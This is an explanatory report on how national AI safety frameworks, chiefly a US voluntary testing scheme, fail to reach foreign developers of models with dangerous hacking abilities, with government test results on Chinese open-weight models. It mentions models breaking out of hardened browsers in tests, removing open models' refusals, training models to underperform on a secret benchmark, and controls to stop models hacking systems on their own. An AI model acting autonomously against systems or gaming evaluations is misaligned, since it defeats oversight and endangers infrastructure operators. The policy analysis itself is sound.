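# Jurisdictional gaps in AI safety regulation: how developers abroad can reach dangerous cyber capabilities outside a national framework

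## What cyber-capability thresholds are and how far a state's authority extends

A jurisdictional gap in AI safety regulation exists where an AI model can do serious harm inside a country whose government has no authority over the company that made it. Hacking is a clear example because attacks travel over the internet and much the same software runs everywhere. In 2026, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced models that can find unknown security flaws in widely used programs and turn them into working attacks with little or no human help. The US government can ask such companies to hand over a model for testing before release, and Congress could require them to. Neither has the same power over a developer in Beijing or Paris, though a model from either city could be used to attack the same American banks and hospitals.

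### Frontier models, open and closed

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of export controls on AI, applies the term to systems such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but not to the narrower AI tools that security products have used for years. An ability that only the leading model has at first may later appear in other developers' models, and this delay is the lag. A follower can try to shorten the lag by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

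A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on servers it controls and sells access through a website or a programming interface. It can monitor what customers ask for, refuse requests, close accounts and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it and train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot take it back. American companies such as Meta pioneered this kind of release, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, but Chinese companies now lead it. A regulator can therefore stop every use of a closed model with an order to its developer, but such an order stops very little use of an open-weight model once the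 weights are public.

### Why hacking skill serves both sides

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do something its developers did not intend. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

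Attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws in software, which is why security people call the skill dual-use. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview read the code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found a 27-year-old flaw in how it handles acknowledgements of network traffic. Anyone able to connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the flaw to crash it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who patched it, but a criminal who had run the same search would have found the same flaw.

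Developers cannot easily train a model to patch software vulnerabilities without also making it better at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which improved both patching and exploitation. If this holds generally, any developer that builds a good enough coding model will probably also produce a good hacking model, whether or not it intends to.

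Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends partly on timing. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic point to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect language models to eventually follow the same course, after a transition that could be rough. The transition may be rough because finding flaws now takes little effort, while people still need time to check the reports and fix the code. When the researchers wrote, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

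OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief and perhaps temporary advantage. "Preparation window" is a more exact term for the time defenders have between learning of a capability and its arrival in a model without equivalent safeguards. A developer anywhere in the world can close that window by releasing such a model.

### Cyber-capability thresholds

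A cyber-capability threshold is a defined level of hacking ability at which a developer or government applies extra tests or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, compares several bases for setting thresholds. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. An estimate of the risk itself would be ideal, but nobody can make one reliably. Capability is a better guide to danger than computing power and can be estimated more reliably than risk, and developers use it most often for cyber risk.

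OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, has two such levels. A model is "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit the scale of hacking, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it meets either of two tougher conditions:

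- Equipped with tools but without human intervention, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, "hardened" meaning that defenders have already closed the easy ways in.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy of attack against hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

OpenAI is concerned with what it calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

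At High, OpenAI commits to having safeguards against misuse before it releases a model. At Critical, it also wants safeguards during development, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient. Neither level is a ban, as the case of Astra shows. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, then a forthcoming model, and was pausing internal activities with it that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, making Astra the first model to receive it. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer, and had gone from an ordinary user account on a hardened operating system to full control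 of the machine. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and exploiting flaws, and according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* made it available only to vetted customers.

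OpenAI made all of these decisions itself. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result. OpenAI can also change its thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework just as Astra was nearing its upper threshold.

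Other developers have set different thresholds. Amazon set its threshold at a model that would let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Meta described an outcome instead, such as the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. Google DeepMind wrote of "sufficient uplift" to high-impact attacks, which leaves much to the judgment of whoever applies it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers have no common measure of "significant" help to an attacker and little agreement on best practice in defence. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's. Testers can still establish by experiment whether a model breaks into a patched browser unaided, and the result does not depend on where its developer is.

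A developer's location does affect whether anyone has promised to test its models against capability thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the research organisation METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds. The twelve included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada, but no Chinese developer.

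### Mythos Preview and the governments

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could start fixing vulnerabilities. It also warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", potentially to actors who are not committed to deploying them safely.

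Outsiders could check only part of this. A few of the flaws already had patches, so Anthropic could describe them in detail. For others, Carlini and colleagues published cryptographic fingerprints of their findings and promised to release the underlying documents once maintainers had fixed the code. They also had contractors review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Woodward and Rogoyski are wary of such announcements in general, because AI companies need enormous investment and talk of dangerous products helps attract attention. That is a fair reason to discount the tone, but it does not explain the patched flaws. OpenAI's results with Astra five months later support the same conclusion, though they also come from the developer.

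Governments responded before the argument was settled. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure they were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. The following week, the model worried finance officials from around the world at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) found "far more questions than answers".

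In Washington, the alarm briefly made stricter regulation seem possible. Hassett floated a licensing system for AI models similar to drug approval, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. Industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, and the executive order the White House issued on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme for early government access to the most cyber-capable models. CSIS traces the order to Mythos, which probably explains the urgency but is less likely to explain the origin of all the government's plans. One of the sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a related plan, to safety-test AI that government bodies use, was under way before the model appeared.

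### Making rules and enforcing them

Jurisdiction commonly means a state's legal authority to set and enforce rules (Ryngaert, *Jurisdiction*, 2019). International lawyers distinguish prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make rules, from enforcement jurisdiction, the power to carry them out, for instance by searching premises, seizing equipment or collecting fines. They treat the power of courts to hear cases as a third form. A state normally has all three powers at home, but abroad it may have one without the others.

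International law allows a state to make rules on several grounds. The simplest is territory: a state may regulate people, property and conduct inside its borders. A state may also regulate what its nationals do elsewhere, and a company's nationality is usually that of the state where it is incorporated. Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct that takes place elsewhere but has "a substantial effect within its territory", according to the American Law Institute's summary of the law, the Restatement (Fourth), excerpted in H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States*. In *Extraterritoriality*, Kamminga (2020) uses the title term for a state's authority over persons, property or events beyond its territory. These grounds have no fixed ranking, so two states can have valid claims to regulate the same developer.

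Enforcement is much more closely tied to territory, as *State jurisdiction*, a short guide from the human rights organisation AJAR, states. Suppose country A forbids the release of any model above a certain threshold without a government test. A developer in country B releases one anyway, and criminals use it against hospitals in A. Country A may declare the release unlawful because of its effects, but it cannot inspect the developer's servers unless B consents.

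Even as a ground for making rules, the effects doctrine fits AI testing imperfectly. A user of the model, not its developer, attacks the hospital, so A would have to trace the damage through that user back to the developer's decision to release the model. The Restatement's wording also covers conduct that *has* a substantial effect, whereas testing before release is meant to allow action before any effect occurs.

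The home state, where a developer is based and officials can compel it to act, has none of these difficulties. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. A market state, where people use or can buy a model whether or not its developer is there, can regulate what happens within its territory but cannot bring about a shutdown like this.

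That directive was binding law, but the executive order of the same month is a voluntary framework, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. According to the text quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), nothing in the order's section on testing authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The distinction between binding and voluntary instruments is not always this clear. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR considers alongside the companies' own policies, legally obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds inside it.

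One advantage of a voluntary framework over a statute is that it does not require jurisdiction. Naver and G42 published their policies without an order from Washington, and any developer abroad could accept an invitation to submit a model for testing. A developer could also refuse, which would leave the inviting government with only the powers it already had over a foreign company.

A cyber-capability threshold is defined by what a model can do to well-defended computers, wherever its developer is based. A national framework binds only certain developers, or invites them to take part, so a model can cross the threshold while its developer remains outside the framework.

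## How the US voluntary framework works and whom it leaves out

The US government offers to test AI models before release under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs federal agencies, and much of it concerns defending government networks. Section 3, which covers new models, gave officials 60 days to produce a secret test of how well a model can hack and a voluntary procedure for developers willing to show the government a model early.

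### The order step by step

The Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security build the test. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which is a little odd because Commerce houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes CAISI as the federal government's main AI testing unit. Commerce's consulting role was added late, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), in which the lobbying firm BGR compares the order with a draft from May.

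The agencies then choose a threshold on the test, and a model that reaches it counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, the phrase covers only the choice of threshold. But the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the NSA as a gatekeeper, which implies that the director also decides whether individual models qualify, and the scheme probably has to work that way in practice.

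It is less clear how much a developer learns about the threshold. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mentions a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies could run it themselves. But Ropes & Gray warn that developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

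A developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government to determine whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. It chooses those partners together with the government. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

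Under the order, the 30 days end when the partners receive the model, not at public release as press accounts often say. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before the partners received it would still comply. The order sets no minimum gap between the partners' access and general release. The May draft allowed up to 90 days, BGR notes, and some industry officials had wanted 14.

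The early access is useful because the order also creates a clearinghouse under the Treasury for software vulnerabilities. Its staff are to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm the ones that matter and help distribute patches. If a partner such as a bank used a new model to find a serious flaw in its software, the clearinghouse could warn others before criminals had the same model.

The no-licensing clause at the end of Section 3 covers development and publication as well as release, so officials cannot use the section to hold back a model that performs alarmingly well on the test. They have other powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in the same month, and Congress can still pass a licensing law.

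Section 3 does not limit the offer to American companies. It uses the term "AI developers" throughout, so a company in Paris or Beijing could in principle ask for a determination.

### The unpublished August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials took a wider group through the text. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among the attendees. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most small and open-source developers were absent from these conversations. Officials did not let attendees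 scan or photograph the document, and on 9 September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies were still relying largely on memory.

Outsiders know about the framework from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reported that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art capabilities" or "national security risks". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model while officials examined it. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible.

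The restriction to closed models matters most for developers abroad. Under the June order, a model qualifies on hacking ability alone. The August definition can cover one model and exclude another with identical scores because the first developer sells access and the second publishes the weights. Nolan points out that this excludes the releases that worry Washington most, those of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It also excludes American open-weight models, and companies that make them told her they were unsure whether they could submit one at all.

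The framework also explicitly states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released. The statement adds little legally, since a voluntary scheme could not restrict them anyway, but it is better evidence of what the administration wants. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, suggested that officials seem more afraid of an oligopoly of closed AI companies than of Chinese competition. The statement also has a practical explanation, since a secure room and an access log make much less sense for weights that anyone will be able to download a month later than for weights the developer means to keep secret.

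Reports differ on which companies have joined the framework. Nolan writes that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. The large American developers are evidently cooperating, but the terms are unclear. Some were cooperating before the framework existed. Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to pre-release evaluations after Mythos, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, and the government worked with OpenAI ahead of the July release of GPT-5.6.

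More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that officials had not made clear whether any foreign government could count as a trusted partner. A developer in an allied country therefore has no text to consult before deciding whether to volunteer, and its own government may be unable to help.

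### The accord of 29 September

Eight weeks after the August meeting, the administration added a second voluntary instrument. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a one-page document, signed by Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. It is public, and it concerns how companies supervise themselves. The signatories committed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

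- Technical controls inside the company, to monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity and to keep them from hacking into systems on their own.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, so two signatories could pass audits that apply quite different standards. It also does not give the government access before release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

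Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it may have slightly more force than that. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute, discusses the argument that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, could punish a company for breaking a public promise. If so, the accord gives officials some power over the six companies that signed it, but none over companies that made no promise.

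All six signatories are American, but several other American companies did not sign. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the ceremony without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft had also been at the August meeting on the testing framework, so a company can cooperate with one scheme without joining the other.

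On 3 December, the signatories met administration officials and accepted a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives 31 December 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. The companies will also aim to have their board committees meet by the end of January. They plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The controls are to cover certain "critical areas", which the parties had not yet fully defined, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor. The December commitments add detail to the accord but do not extend it to anyone abroad.

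### Why a company volunteers

An American developer that takes part in the voluntary framework exposes valuable trade secrets to officials, may lose the use of its own model for weeks, and lets the government help choose which customers get early access. It accepts this mostly to stay on good terms with Washington.

The most immediate reason to take part is goodwill. One source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and Anthropic's experience in June showed that a bad turn in that relationship can keep models off the market. Its two models returned only after the company had worked with the government on their security. A developer that has officials examine its model before release can reasonably hope to avoid a similar disruption.

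A developer in Beijing has much less to gain from submitting a model. American officials cannot switch off its models worldwide, and its standing depends far more on its own government. US officials could make it harder for the company to do business in the United States, for instance through the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence for certain dealings, or through conditions on hosting Chinese models. But Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who spoke to Axios, described the restriction of Chinese models as a separate fight still under negotiation, so a Chinese company could not assume that submitting a model would spare it from such measures.

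Government contracts are another reason to cooperate. In spring 2026, officials were discussing a plan to safety-test the AI that government bodies use. The plan would have put the Pentagon in charge, Axios reported, and made testing a condition of access to a large market. Anthropic had already learned that a security label could hinder sales. Reuters' *White House drafts guidance to bypass Anthropic's risk flag* (2026), relaying an Axios report that Reuters could not verify, described draft guidance to let agencies adopt the company's new models despite its designation as a supply-chain risk. Moonshot and Alibaba have little prospect of selling to the Pentagon whatever tests they pass, and American officials have even considered an advisory against using Chinese models at all. Private American companies are a more realistic market, but they can download open weights without government approval.

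Companies also cooperate because they fear binding rules. By cooperating voluntarily, they can argue that a statute is unnecessary. A statute is a real possibility, since the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework. Newsday reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. Ropes & Gray expects that, even without a statute, voluntary schemes with broad participation may become the standard by which others judge a company's care, and that companies that don't take part may face informal pressure.

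A developer in Beijing may have the opposite incentive, because a strict American licensing law would fall first on its American competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House adviser, told Axios that even the present treatment of open models could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

A foreign developer would also have more to lose by taking part than an American one, because it would be giving an unreleased model to another country's intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray expects this to raise sovereignty and security concerns in the developer's home country. That applies to France as well as China. A French company is still more likely to volunteer than a Chinese one, since it may want American banks and allied governments as customers and could see value in having passed an American review.

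### Four separate failures

When a national framework of this kind meets a developer abroad, it can fail in four ways:

- **No legal reach.** The government cannot compel the developer to submit a model.
- **No incentive.** The developer does not gain enough by volunteering.
- **No shared test.** The developer cannot measure its model against the threshold, even if it wants to.
- **No information before release.** The government learns what the model can do only when everyone else can use it.

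A Chinese open-weight release can involve all of these problems at once, but a government could fix any one of them and still have the others. If Congress made testing compulsory, officials could enforce the rule against OpenAI but still could not inspect servers in Beijing. The order's section on criminal law does not help much either. It tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, wherever the model came from, which does not cover a developer that only published the weights.

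Suppose instead that Washington offered a Chinese company something it wanted, such as secure access to American customers, in return for testing. Because the benchmark is secret, the company could not check its model before deciding whether to submit it, or choose to hold back a model because it had crossed the American threshold. There are good reasons for some secrecy, since a published test could reveal which attacks the NSA considers feasible, and developers could train a model to do badly on it. But a secret threshold cannot serve as a common standard. A foreign developer could turn to published thresholds such as OpenAI's, but it could not know whether the NSA draws the line in the same place.

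Information before release is the easiest of the four to supply on its own. A developer in Beijing could announce a release date a month ahead and publish its own results on hacking tests without accepting American authority or seeing the classified benchmark. Defenders would know that a model was coming, though they would have to rely on the company's own account of how dangerous it was. If a developer instead passed a shared test in private and told nobody, the US government would have a common standard but no warning of the release.

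American developers can cause the last failure too. Any of them may decline to submit a model, and one that publishes its weights appears to fall outside the framework's definition. But officials can respond to an American developer by withholding contracts, using existing export controls or asking Congress for a law that American courts would enforce. The domestic gap exists because the government chose a voluntary scheme, which it could change, but it would need another government's help to impose rules on a developer in Beijing.

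### Testing a model without its developer's help

Some of these concerns have a good answer, because testers do not need a developer's permission to examine a model that is already public. If the weights are open, they can remove the model's refusals and test it in a cyber range, a simulated network built for practising attacks. Government testers have examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in this way. This method has an advantage over cooperating with the developer, since testers work with exactly what an attacker would have and the developer cannot limit what they try.

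Testing works less well for a closed model from abroad. Testers have to go through the developer's interface, where the company can refuse their requests or close their account. Safeguards that testers cannot switch off may also hide part of the model's ability, so a weak result could be due to the safeguards rather than the model's limits.

In both cases, a test after release comes too late for some of its purposes. The 30 days in the order give officials time to look for dangerous abilities, and the partners time to start patching, while the developer still controls who has the model. Once the weights are public, attackers and testers get the model on the same day. If the testers need three weeks to reach a finding, attackers will have had the model for three weeks by the time defenders read the finding.

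Officials also lose the chance to have the developer make changes. In June, they could have Anthropic strengthen the security of its models. A finding about an open-weight model already in circulation can lead to better defences, but it comes too late for the developer to secure that model. A cooperating developer can also tell officials about models it is still training, as the order's first step envisages, whereas officials who download a model can learn only about that one.

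Late tests are still worth doing. Defenders can use the same weights to search their own software for vulnerabilities, and careful measurement corrects claims that understate or exaggerate the danger of a foreign model. But testing requires a body with enough staff and authority. In August, The Next Web described the agency at the centre of US testing as fragile, noting that the head of the country's AI safety body had resigned after three months.

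Tests of American models can also give some warning about foreign ones. If an ability appears first in a closed American model, the government can learn of it through testing and begin preparing before a developer abroad catches up. The framework can therefore help somewhat against models it will never cover, as long as American developers stay ahead and keep submitting their models. The length of the warning depends on how far behind foreign developers are.

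## How far behind developers abroad are

In the summer of 2026, the best Chinese models could hack about as well as American models from four to seven months earlier. This estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government, and is based on two models. Estimates from other tests that year range from three to eight months, largely because the tests measure different things. Almost all of the evidence is about China, because testers chose the strongest open-weight models available and those were Chinese. The figures are therefore a poor guide to developers in countries such as France or South Korea.

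### How testers measure lag

Testers give a trailing developer's model a set of tasks, find the earliest leading model that did about as well, and compare the two release dates. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If GLM-5.2's scores are closest to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, it is about four months behind.

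The measured gap depends on the tasks, since a model can be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. It also depends on which dates the testers use. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so anyone who wanted to run the model privately had to wait. Developers also have their models for some time before release, and outsiders rarely know how long.

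How much weaker a follower's models are depends on how fast the leaders are improving, as well as on the lag in months. AISI tracks the length of hacking task that leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. If the doubling time fell to three months, a seven-month lag would mean tasks only a fifth as long. A foreign developer could therefore shorten its lag by a few weeks and still fall further behind in ability.

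### AISI's July 2026 study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with earlier closed models. Most of its evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as web hacking, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

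AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to plan and carry out the rest alone. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on the 70 short tasks | Closest match on The Last Ones |
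|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months earlier | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Opus 4.5, 5 months earlier | None; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, from 7 months earlier |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the range, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders in hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's five-month lag on the short tasks may also be an underestimate. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reads AISI's results as placing V4-Pro between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. GLM-5.2's four-month lag looks more reliable because its match with Opus 4.6 held at all four levels of difficulty. The closest matches also stayed the same when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens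 per task.

Both models did relatively worse on the long attack than on the short tasks. AISI gives the range less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The planning problem would probably disappear as general models improve, even without work specific to hacking.

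For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months. CAISI's results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, are consistent with that. The model solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 73.5% and Anthropic's Opus 4, by then more than five months old, solved 46.9%. The gap has probably narrowed, but two models are weak evidence of a trend, and AISI is uncertain whether the gap will keep changing.

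The lag in hacking also seems to be shorter than the lag in general ability. Like AISI, CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, but it judged the model's overall ability to be on par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That puts GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found V4-Pro about eight months behind across subjects including mathematics and science. A government that watched only general test scores could therefore overestimate how much time it has.

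Open-weight models were also much cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the range about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra attempts help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

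Another of AISI's caveats is that its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they probably underestimated them slightly. But the ranges have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that does well there may fail against a company that is watching its network. AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, since the level GLM-5.2 had reached predates that jump.

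### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before the model's weights were due to be released, and covers only a few tests because of how the model was hosted at the time.

One of them was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each milestone, from crashing the program, to reading and writing its memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide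 margin*.

K3 did worst at the final milestone, code execution, which it achieved on none of the 41 flaws. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 could often make V8 misbehave in ways that would help an attacker, but it could not take over the program.

Small differences on this benchmark mean little, since CAISI had given GLM-5.2 a different score, 21.4%, two weeks earlier. K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than the difference between those two scores, and its 44-point deficit to the American leaders is far larger.

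K3 looks better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to do that. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed three runs out of ten, and a later version completed six, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and K3 came out on 16 July, so K3 was 100 days behind if one completion counts as a match.

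That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten runs are too few to show how reliable K3 is. A model that succeeds only 3% of the time still has about a one in four chance of completing at least one of ten runs, so K3 might be much less reliable than its result suggests. It could also be more reliable.

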